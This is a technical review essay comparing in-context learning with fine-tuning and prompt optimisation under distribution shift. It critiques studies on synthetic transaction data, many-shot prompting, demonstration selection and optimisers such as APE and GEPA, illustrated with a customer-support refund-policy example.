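A study from June 2026 makes a much stronger claim about where examples stop working. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked two models to generate artificial credit card transactions that resembled a real log. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Each prompt described the fields and included 0, 1, 5 or 10 real records. For comparison, Pelusi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 10% or 50% of the log and gave the adapted models no examples. They collected 10,000 valid records in each setting and measured the total variation distance for each field:

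TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

P(v) is the share of real records with value v, and Q(v) is the share of generated records with that value. A distance of 0 means the frequencies are identical, and 1 means no value appears in both sets.

| Field | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, 10 examples | Qwen, LoRA 10% | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, 10 examples | Mistral, LoRA 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
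| Transaction category | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| State | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average of seven numerical fields | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Examples clearly improved the numbers but barely changed the average over the four categorical fields. Pelusi and colleagues conclude that in-context learning cannot update the prior over categories that a model learned in pre-training, and that only changing the weights can close the gap.

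The job field is their main evidence, but it cannot support that conclusion. It has 494 different labels, and the most common makes up 0.75% of records. Ten records can contain at most ten labels, which together cover at most 7.5% of the real data. A generator that reproduced those ten perfectly and nothing else would still have a distance of at least 0.925. If the ten were of average frequency, the distance would be about 0.98, which is what Qwen scored. The models may have had a strong prior that the examples did not shift, but a model with no prior could have done equally badly, because the prompt did not contain enough information about the distribution of jobs. Even with 1,000 records, a generator that copied their label frequencies exactly would have a distance of roughly 0.3.

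This argument assumes that the same ten records were used for all 10,000 outputs, but Pelusi and colleagues do not report whether that was the case. If ten new records were drawn for each output, the model could have closely reproduced the real distribution by copying one job from each prompt, so its failure to match that distribution would be strong evidence of a limit.

Gender is more informative, since it has only two values and a model needs no examples to know both. With no examples, Mistral's split was within 0.2 percentage points of the real one. With ten, it was off by 30 points, and Qwen's was off by 44. If the real split is close to even, Qwen gave about 94% of its records the same gender. Prompting failed here, and missing labels don't explain why. A locked prior doesn't explain it either, because the examples would not have changed the split. The models moved away from a good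 prior, apparently because they over-reacted to the few records in the prompt. The pattern also suggests that those records were the same in every prompt, because over-reactions to freshly drawn records should have largely cancelled out.

The state field improved, with its distance falling by about half in both models. For Qwen, this gain almost cancels the loss on gender, which is why the categorical average looks flat. "Lock-in" is a poor name for this pattern because the fields moved a lot, in opposite directions.

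Pelusi and colleagues also found that neither model generated any fraudulent transactions from a prompt, although 0.58% of the real transactions are fraudulent. Ten random records would include a fraud only about 6% of the time. The researchers also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest, so even a model that gave every transaction the correct 0.58% chance of fraud would never have produced one.

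With Qwen, LoRA did far better on the categories than prompting with ten examples, but it used a tenth of the log rather than ten rows, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of more data. Mistral's adapter trained on 10% of the log produced invalid records in 41% of attempts, compared with about 1% for the same model with ten examples. The adapter trained on 50% produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts. Qwen's adapters made no format errors, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause them, but they are worth testing for.

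The evidence on memorisation is weaker. Records from the LoRA models were, on average, closer to real records than real records were to each other, with distance ratios of 0.86 to 0.95. Pelusi and colleagues treat any ratio below 1 as a sign of memorisation. But a model that generated typical transactions and few outliers could also score below 1 without memorising anything. Near-exact copies made up 0.05% to 0.10% of Qwen's records with LoRA, and 0.10% of its records with ten examples in the prompt.

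Larger models can use examples in the prompt to override a strong prior. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited images to contradict models' priors, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. Models asked to count the legs often answer "two". Sixteen demonstrations, mixing edited and ordinary images where possible, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27 percentage points on edited images and 3 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on edited images and lost 2 on ordinary ones. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, close in size to those of Pelusi and colleagues, gained less.

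Here too the examples could make the model overcorrect. On leg counting, the largest model gained 29 points on edited images and lost 6 on ordinary ones. A prompt full of exceptions makes exceptions look common, so a company that adds ten examples of refused refunds should check that its assistant still grants valid ones. Wang and colleagues also found that demonstrations helped little where the visual skill was weak or absent, which fits the idea that demonstrations mostly redirect abilities a model already has.

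### Four demonstrations against 160 answers

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) compares prompting with LoRA on 18 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt contains four demonstrations. The LoRA adapter is trained on 160 answers for the nine behaviours, and on rows from each benchmark's training set for the four standard benchmarks. The table gives the average gain over the unadapted model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

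| What the model had to do | Four demonstrations | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a trait (French, bullet points, pirate, grumpy critic) | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Transform the input (copy it, return its last word, echo it on a condition) | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Apply an arbitrary table (letter cipher, word lookup) | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Four standard benchmarks | 0.07 | 0.17 |

LoRA had forty times as many examples of each behaviour, so most of these gaps are weak evidence about the methods themselves. Comparisons that give both methods the same growing set of examples are more informative. The trait scores are also unfair to prompting. For the pirate and the grumpy critic, Gröger and colleagues measured word overlap with a set of reference answers whose style LoRA had learned to reproduce closely. Four demonstrations raised the pirate score by only 0.11 on average, yet nine of the ten models whose output the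 researchers read used pirate language in 36% to 99% of their replies. The training answers for all four traits also came from the same model under an instruction to behave that way, so an operator who wanted replies in French, for example, could have used the instruction instead of examples.

The results on the arbitrary tables are harder to explain away. Four examples could cover only 4 of the 26 entries, so Gröger and colleagues put the whole table in the prompt before the examples. This gave the models all the information they needed, but they improved very little. Because the test queries were new, a model could not simply copy an earlier answer and had to work out which entry applied, then use it. The prompt presented the task as a pattern to continue, and a direct instruction to consult the table might have worked better. Even so, putting a rule in the context does not guarantee that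 a model will apply it.

Part of the apparent limit of prompting in Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Pelusi and colleagues used, has largely disappeared in newer Qwen models. On the traits, four demonstrations produced a gain of only 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.56 from LoRA. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gain was 0.52 from demonstrations and 0.63 from LoRA, and in Qwen3.6-27B it was 0.56 and 0.61.

Gröger and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning, and their results blur the usual contrast between prompts that select abilities and training that adds them. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state in the same way for every input. Across 17 benchmarks, this reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. A vector that is the same for every input cannot contain a separate answer for each question, so most of the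 skill must have been in the model already. Demonstrations produced similar behaviour through changes that depended more on the input. On such tasks, what the original model can do therefore limits both light fine-tuning and prompting.

### Longer prompts

None of these language-model experiments used more than 32 demonstrations, although many current models accept far longer prompts. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hundreds of examples brought further gains, especially on tasks with many possible labels. Pelusi's task was of this kind, and ten records gave the models very little information about its 494 jobs. But in a 2025 study that *AdapShot* describes, some models got worse from 16,000 tokens when they had to combine information from all the examples, though models could handle 64,000 when they only had to find examples similar to the query.

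Nobody appears to have published a comparable many-example test on the frontier models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from 2025 models that were given corrections rather than demonstrations. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models received written feedback on their mistakes over several turns but made only limited use of it. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones.

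## Can examples from the new distribution replace fine-tuning on it?

The company could put its 300 approved replies from after the refund change into the prompt or into a training set. Researchers have compared these two options for years, but the older comparisons measured how well each method's performance holds up under a shift rather than how well the method adapts to it.

### The dispute over robustness

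Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models. Their source was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and their targets were 15 other datasets, with texts ranging from Amazon reviews to medical articles. Models that do well on the source usually do well on the targets too, so they compared models at equal source scores. They fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far other models departed from it:

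effective robustness = target score − the target score that the trend predicts from the source score

If fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD average 60 on other datasets, a prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 65 on the others has an effective robustness of 5 points.

By this measure, prompted models, with or without demonstrations, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. Raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 also made GPT-style models less robust. But the best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD and roughly equalled it on the targets. Its score fell further under the shift only because it started higher, so the larger drop is no reason to prefer the prompted model.

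The models with equal source scores also differed in size, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Mosbach and colleagues instead kept the model and the number of examples the same. They gave each of seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to cause errors in models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The customer called the driver" does not imply "The driver called the customer".

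Up to 2.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored within 3 points of each other on the target, mostly because neither had learned much. Fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion, but at 30 billion the methods were again within 2 points of each other. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion, but that result comes from choosing the version of each model that did best on the target. Fifty labelled target examples were enough to make this choice for a 13-billion-parameter model, but that is three times as many as the models learned from, and an operator who had them could have put them in the prompt.

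Both groups took all their demonstrations and training examples from the source distribution, so their results are relevant to a company that hasn't noticed a shift or has no labels from after it. A company with 300 new tickets can learn more from "in-distribution" experiments, in which the examples and test cases come from the same distribution. For this company, both would come from the queue after the policy change.

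### Facts that have to be combined

Fine-tuning can teach a model a statement without teaching it what follows from the statement. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, supplying the same data either in the prompt or through training. One dataset had 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities, and some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions. In the test, the model saw a description and chose from four names.

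The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned to pick names that appeared at the end of training sentences, where the correct names never appeared. A support assistant could have the same problem with a sentence such as "the T2 thermostat replaces the T1". After fine-tuning on it, the assistant might explain what the T2 replaces but fail to tell a T1 owner what to buy.

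Prompting had a smaller advantage on other data. Lampinen and colleagues also wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, using invented words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on reversed statements and on conclusions that required combining two facts, but barely better on categories for which the articles gave only one fact. On the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents because longer contexts caused interference, so the comparison probably understates how well prompting would do if the model used its context perfectly. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some of these tests.

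The weakness of fine-tuning was fairly easy to repair. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often beat prompting, even with the 8-billion-parameter model. The model could evidently learn the missing conclusions, but training on the original sentences alone did not teach them. This suggests that fine-tuning on a changed policy would work better if the training data stated the rule in several ways and spelled out its consequences.

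Drafting a reply is more like following a procedure than recalling a fact. In a preliminary test of procedure-following, the model had to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules. Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning with few examples, but more examples hardly changed its score, while the score from fine-tuning kept rising.

### When more examples stop helping

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task using meaningless strings. They trained or prompted 18 open models, of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on strings generated by an artificial grammar. Each model then had to assign a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings made invalid by a single edit. They scored this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

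Every model reached an AUC above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting results varied far more. With up to 32 strings, which fit in every model's context, the average AUC ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, though prompting came close in a few, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Newer or larger models were not always better at learning from their prompts. For example, Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting did worst when the strings used tokens that are rare in pretraining data, which might matter for a queue full of unfamiliar product codes.

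They also tested the models on versions of the grammar with one to five changed rules. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. But nothing in the examples showed what the new rules were, so even a perfect learner of the old grammar would have failed. The similar results are therefore a reason to collect examples from after a change, but they don't show that the two methods would use those examples equally well. In natural language, where the shift didn't change the task, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had.

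*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest figures on how each method uses additional data. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two, using Gemma-2 models on 23 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Labelled examples | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
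|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

Five times as much data made no real difference to accuracy with prompting, but it raised accuracy with fine-tuning by 10 to 23 points. The prompting figures are for whichever number of demonstrations worked best, so the difference isn't due to putting too many demonstrations in the prompt. If accuracy changes linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, fine-tuning overtakes prompting at about 40 examples for the largest model and 60 for the smallest.

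That estimate depends on the fine-tuning method, the prompts and the model. When Bornschein and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy with 30 examples rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, already above prompting. However, their prompts contained examples but no instructions, so the models had to infer each task. Operators would normally describe the task, which could increase the number of examples fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting. The levelling-off also depends partly on the model. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, rose from 72.8% to 76.6% through prompting alone when it had more examples to draw on.

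The gap also depends on the task. On 11 standard language tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, prompting and fine-tuning scored within a point of each other for the two larger Gemma models. The gap was much larger on a task that required tracking whether the number of ones in a 20-digit string was even or odd. Gemma-2 27B reached at most about 2% with 300 examples in its prompt, but fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised it to 100%. Support tickets probably resemble the language tasks more than the digit strings, so the company should not count on a 10-point gain from fine-tuning.

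The combined method did best at every size and amount of data in the table. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, draw several other labelled examples and place them in front of it, as in an ordinary prompt.
2. Train the model to produce the answers in that sequence.
3. In use, place labelled examples in front of each new query too.

With 30 examples, this method brought the 9-billion-parameter model to 68.7%, almost matching what fine-tuning alone achieved with 150. Most of the benefit came from the first demonstration in the prompt, and adding more than about five helped little. The method therefore needs a longer prompt than fine-tuning alone, but only by a few demonstrations.

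A company with few labels must also choose training settings without giving up labels for a separate validation set. Bornschein and colleagues tested the model on each new example before training on it, then compared settings by their average score over the whole sequence. The choice of settings mattered a good deal for ordinary fine-tuning. With 150 examples, using the same settings for every task lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.2%, while the combined method lost only one point.

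### How many labels does it take?

The crossover point varies widely between studies. In the LoRA result above, it came before 30 examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three demonstrations matched instruction tuning on 5,000 examples, and tuning did better only with more data than that. Performance with demonstrations fell sharply once the prompt held more than 900 of them.

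In practice, the two candidates are often different models, such as a large commercial model that a company can only prompt and a small model that it can retrain. *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on five legal and biomedical datasets. The small models used active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases for experts to label next. The prompted model was better at the start and again just after a drift in the data, but the small model overtook it as labels accumulated.

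*Human Still Wins over LLM* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, gives a rough count of the labels a small model needs to match a large prompted one. It compared T5-base, which has 220 million parameters and was trained on batches of 16 expert labels, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had up to ten demonstrations in the prompt. T5 passed GPT-3.5 within a few hundred labels and reached GPT-4's level after several hundred on most of the four datasets.

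The total number of labels can be misleading when some categories are rare. In the dataset of unfair clauses in online terms of service, about 90% of the test cases had no unfair clause. T5 answered "none" every time for the first 20 rounds, or 320 labels, because it had too few examples of the rare categories. It then quickly learned those categories and overtook both GPT models. The support company has the same problem, since only about 18 of its 300 new tickets, or 6%, are about late returns.

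The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so a small model would probably need more labels to catch up today, if it could at all. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash with five demonstrations scored higher at translating English into Efik, a Nigerian language, than an open model with both LoRA fine-tuning and 250 demonstrations. For Maltese, however, *MELABenchv1* (2025) reports that small fine-tuned models kept a significant lead over prompted models on most tasks, although a single demonstration narrowed the gap.

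Not all labels have to come from experts. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a language model produced 25,000 labels for hate speech on TikTok for $29. A classifier trained on them reached an F1 score of 0.771, compared with 0.726 for one trained on human labels that cost $316. Human labels were still better for one of the four classifiers tested. Under covariate shift, this makes the crossover much cheaper to reach. After a concept shift, the labelling model's prompt must include the new rule, or the model will produce thousands of labels that follow the old one.

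### Switching between two models

If the prompted model is better after a shift and the retrained one is better later, a system can keep both. Lu and colleagues (2026) added an automatic switch that sends each case to whichever model is currently performing better. In simulated drift on two mental health datasets, the switch was 96% to 98% accurate, and the combined system consistently outperformed either model alone. The comparison with each model alone is more informative than the switch's accuracy, because a switch can be highly accurate just by always choosing a model that is better most of the time.

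A simple way to build such a switch is to have both models answer a sample of tickets, label that sample, and use the model with the better recent record. A larger sample makes the choice more reliable. Suppose only the small model is right on 10% of tickets and only the prompted model is right on another 5%. A switch based on the last 50 labelled tickets will choose the better model about 80% of the time, while one based on the last 200 will do so about 97% of the time.

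How quickly a longer record reflects a shift depends on how severe the shift is. If the small model's 5-point lead suddenly becomes a 30-point deficit, the model loses its overall lead across the last 200 tickets after about 29 new ones. At fifty tickets a day, that takes less than a day if someone labels them at once. If the small model falls only 5 points behind, losing the overall lead takes 100 tickets, or two days.

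The refund change is harder to catch. An overall drop of about five points would only erase the small model's lead, so the switch might keep sending that model the late returns it now gets wrong. The company would do better to track returns separately, or to send them all to the prompted model until it has retrained the small one.

This arrangement also becomes less useful as the trained model improves. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025), a group of trained classifiers missed 23 malicious conversations. Language models recognised many of these, but a rule that used the classifiers' votes to route cases could benefit from this only when the classifiers had few training labels.

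### Choosing the demonstrations

All these comparisons depend on which examples go into the prompt. The simplest choice is to use the same examples for every query. The main advantage is that the company can test the exact prompt before using it, but a fixed set may miss some kinds of ticket. If the company picks eight of its new tickets at random, there is only a 39% chance that at least one concerns a late return, so it would have to include such cases deliberately.

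The usual alternative to a fixed set of examples is to choose the ones nearest to each query. The system embeds every labelled ticket and the new ticket, then retrieves the few labelled tickets most similar to the new one. For a question about a toaster returned on day 20, it retrieves earlier decisions on similar returns. This makes better use of a pool of 300 than a fixed set can, because 18 relevant examples are enough if the right ones appear each time.

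Nearness can also produce repetition. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) gives the example of a beach photograph for which nearest-neighbour selection fetched several near-copies of one image, which added no information. A common remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which penalises a candidate for resembling the examples already chosen:

score of candidate d = λ × (similarity of d to the query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of d to any example already chosen)

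Suppose λ is 0.5. A near-copy with a similarity of 0.95 to the query and 0.99 to an example already in the prompt scores −0.02. A less similar ticket, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, scores 0.10, so it goes into the prompt instead.

Choosing examples by nearness or variety ignores when they were labelled. After the refund change, the nearest match for a day-20 return may well be a day-20 return from last year, with its refund approved. Choosing the most recent examples is an obvious answer, but researchers have paid it little attention. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) lists methods that select by similarity, uncertainty, coverage and diversity, but none that selects by date.

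The type of shift suggests when to select examples by date. Under concept shift, the company should remove last year's late-return tickets from the pool but can keep the other old tickets. Under covariate shift, selecting only by date would discard useful examples. Under label shift, a handful of recent tickets gives only a rough estimate of the new label frequencies, so correcting the output probabilities is safer.

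### Old examples, new queries

An operator with no labels from the target distribution has to use demonstrations from the source, even though the queries come from the target. Early tests found that mismatched demonstrations could hurt performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the inputs in demonstrations with unrelated sentences but kept the same set of possible labels. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested, and in one case it was worse than with no demonstrations. But random sentences are a harsher test than real source examples, such as last year's tickets.

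*Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (2023) tested a case closer to the support queue, in which ChatGPT handled banking requests from new categories. Demonstrations from the old categories made it worse at grouping the new requests and barely helped it classify them, while demonstrations from the new categories clearly improved both. A fine-tuned model benefited from training on the old categories, which suggests that it learned something general about banking requests that ChatGPT did not learn from its prompt.

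Current models also depend on examples that match the test data. In the 2026 translation study, which tested on sentences from Wikipedia, adding more demonstrations from Wikipedia kept improving the translations, but adding more from the Bible eventually stopped helping or even made the translations worse. Better selection may reduce the problem. *Learn to Select* (2025), which chooses demonstrations partly by their label distributions, reports that its method still worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the examples came from a different dataset, such as film reviews for a test on product reviews.

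Examples from the old distribution or another field can also help when the model needs a way of reasoning more than facts. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) describes models that skip a step or ignore a condition that blocks a conclusion. A demonstration from another field could correct this if it shared the structure of the problem, as some mathematical and logical tasks do. So it might still be worth including an old ticket in which the assistant checks the purchase date, the condition of the product and the exceptions before deciding, once someone has changed the 30 days in it to 14.

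## Do optimised instructions still work after the inputs change?

The support company could use its labelled tickets to search for better instructions instead of choosing examples for the prompt. A prompt optimiser writes candidate instructions, scores them on those tickets and keeps the best. These often work better than instructions a person would write, at least on inputs like those tickets.

### What the search maximises

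Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, write the goal as an expected score. With c for the instructions, the search looks for

c* = the c that maximises E[ r(LLM(c, x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from the source distribution

where LLM(c, x) is the model's output and r scores it against the right answer y. The target distribution appears nowhere in this formula, and the average counts each kind of input only as much as it occurs in the source. Suppose the search has found two candidates:

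| Instructions | Accuracy on kettles and toasters | Accuracy on thermostats | Average with 2% thermostats | Average with 40% thermostats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 89.2% | 74% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

If 2% of last year's tickets were about thermostats, the search chooses A. After the new thermostat sells well, A is 14 points worse than B.

Concept shift causes a different problem, because the labels, y, are the old answers. Instructions that mention the old 30-day refund window score higher on last year's tickets than those that omit it. A better search is therefore more likely to write the old rule into the prompt.

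Both problems differ from overfitting. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says a prompt generalises well when its error on the examples used in the search is close to its error on the distribution they came from. The company can check this with a held-out sample of old tickets, but that sample does not measure the further gap in error between old tickets and new ones.

### Thirty pairs of datasets

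Li and colleagues ran the first direct test of how much a change in inputs affects optimised instructions. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and an optimiser called APE. APE shows a model some labelled examples, asks it to infer the instruction behind them, and keeps the inferred instruction that scores best on further examples. For reviews, commonsense questions, and questions with numerical or text answers, each search had 36 examples for writing instructions and 36 for choosing among them. The other three tasks used 9 or 16 examples for each step.

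The test covered 16 datasets from six tasks, which gave 30 pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers compared a prompt tuned on the source with one tuned on the target. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. Scores are out of 100, with F1 in the first two rows and accuracy in the rest.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Score | Score of a prompt tuned on the target |
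|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with numerical answers | Questions with text answers | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| Questions with text answers | Questions with numerical answers | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | OpenbookQA (science) | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Flipkart product reviews | Yelp reviews | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Amazon reviews | Flipkart product reviews | 85.6 | 85.1 |
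| MNLI sentence pairs | ANLI, a deliberately harder set | 45.4 | 46.0 |

The 43-point gap in the first row arose because the best prompt tuned on numerical questions told the model to answer with a number, even when the answer was a name. Similarly, the best Flipkart prompt asked only for a positive or negative verdict, presumably because few Flipkart examples were neutral, but some Yelp reviews are. Anyone who read these prompts with the new inputs in mind could have spotted both mistakes. The answer format doesn't explain everything, though, because a human-written prompt that allowed either a number or a short phrase scored only 37.1 on the text questions.

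Some transferred prompts beat the native ones. Li and colleagues suggest that varied source data helps, since OpenbookQA had the most varied wording of the three commonsense datasets and its prompts did best on all three. They also tried to predict the gaps from differences in label frequencies and from overlap in wording. Both measures roughly tracked the results for reviews, but neither worked on every task.

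The scores of transferred prompts could also vary widely between runs. Over the five runs, the Flipkart prompts' scores on Yelp had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 0.7 for prompts tuned on Yelp. A company that tunes once on old tickets could therefore get a prompt that transfers well or badly, and it might not be able to tell which from its scores on those tickets.

### Labelling the target by vote

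The remedy that Li and colleagues propose needs inputs from the target but no labels. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source examples into six groups, and have a model write one prompt from each.
2. Use all six prompts to label the target inputs.
3. Keep an input only if enough of the prompts agree on its label. For reviews and commonsense questions, the threshold was five out of six.
4. Mix the kept examples with the source examples in equal numbers, and run the search again on the mixture.

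The table compares this with simpler options, using a single final prompt in each case. The sources were Yelp, SocialIQA and the numerical questions.

| Target | Source examples only | Plus unlabelled target inputs | Plus voted labels | True target labels | Human-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 60.0 |
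| Text answers | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 | 37.1 |

Voting improved all three scores and lowered the source score by at most about half a point. But on the first two targets, most of the gain came from showing the model some unlabelled target inputs while it wrote the instructions, which takes far less work than voting. Voting helped more when all six final prompts also voted on each answer once the system was in use. This raised the Flipkart score to 84.5, compared with 81.3 for six prompts tuned on Yelp alone.

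The method depends on the prompts making different mistakes. If each of the six prompts were right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors were independent, 99.8% of labels with at least five votes would be right. The actual figures were 94% for Flipkart and 84% for OpenbookQA, so the prompts shared some of their errors. They shared nearly all of them on the text questions, where the researchers had to lower the threshold to two votes out of six and only 3.7% of the kept labels were right.

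A concept shift would cause the same failure, so voting suits covariate shift but not a change of rule. All six prompts would come from last year's tickets, so all six would wrongly approve a refund on day 20. In the second search, the new data would then seem to confirm the old rule.

Another approach needs no target data. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) replaces the average score with the worst average over all distributions within a set distance of the source. In the thermostat example, if that distance allowed the share of thermostat tickets to reach 20%, A's worst case would be 82% and B's would be 88%, so the search would choose B. The paper reports a gain of about 25 points on a debugging task under domain shift. But with the usual distance measures, this method only changes the weight of cases already in the evaluation set, so it cannot prepare a prompt for a product that no ticket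 mentions or a refund rule that nobody has announced.

### GEPA: rewriting from failures

APE infers instructions from correct answers. Newer optimisers also learn from the system's mistakes. The best known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
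2. Collect the model's reasoning, its scores and written feedback, such as which documents it failed to find.
3. Have a language model read all this, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions.
4. Test the new prompt on the same three examples. If it beats its parent, score it on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

The choice of prompt in the first step keeps the search varied. For every validation example, GEPA records which prompts score highest. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every example, then picks among the rest, favouring those that score highest on more examples. A prompt that handles warranty claims unusually well can therefore stay in the pool and be developed further, even if its average score is mediocre. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always built on the prompt with the best average, the mean gain across four benchmarks fell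 from 12.4 points to 6.1.

The GEPA paper's main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter on 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Benchmark | How the test data differ from the training data | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Same dataset | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
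| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | Same dataset | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | Same dataset | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | Same dataset | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | A later year | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | New kinds of constraint | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |

GEPA's average lead of six points over GRPO is a strong result for a method that doesn't change the model's weights, although GEPA received written feedback while GRPO received only a score. But four of the six tests involved no deliberate shift, and on those GEPA gained an average of 12.8 points over the untuned system, compared with 3.2 on the two that did. The tasks differ too much to attribute that whole gap to the shift.

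Of the six benchmarks, only IFBench was designed to test new requirements, and its results are mixed. GEPA's gain was about five of the 294 test cases. A variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search scored 28.2, nearly nine points below the untuned system. With GPT-4.1 Mini, however, GEPA gained 4.9 points on IFBench and the merging variant gained 8.2, so a stronger model may write or follow general instructions better.

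GEPA could be especially vulnerable to concept shift because it instructs the rewriting model to find all the niche, domain-specific facts about the task and put them in the instructions. One optimised HotpotQA prompt includes a search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 as an example. In a support queue, the refund window is the sort of fact GEPA would add.

### Tests on new domains

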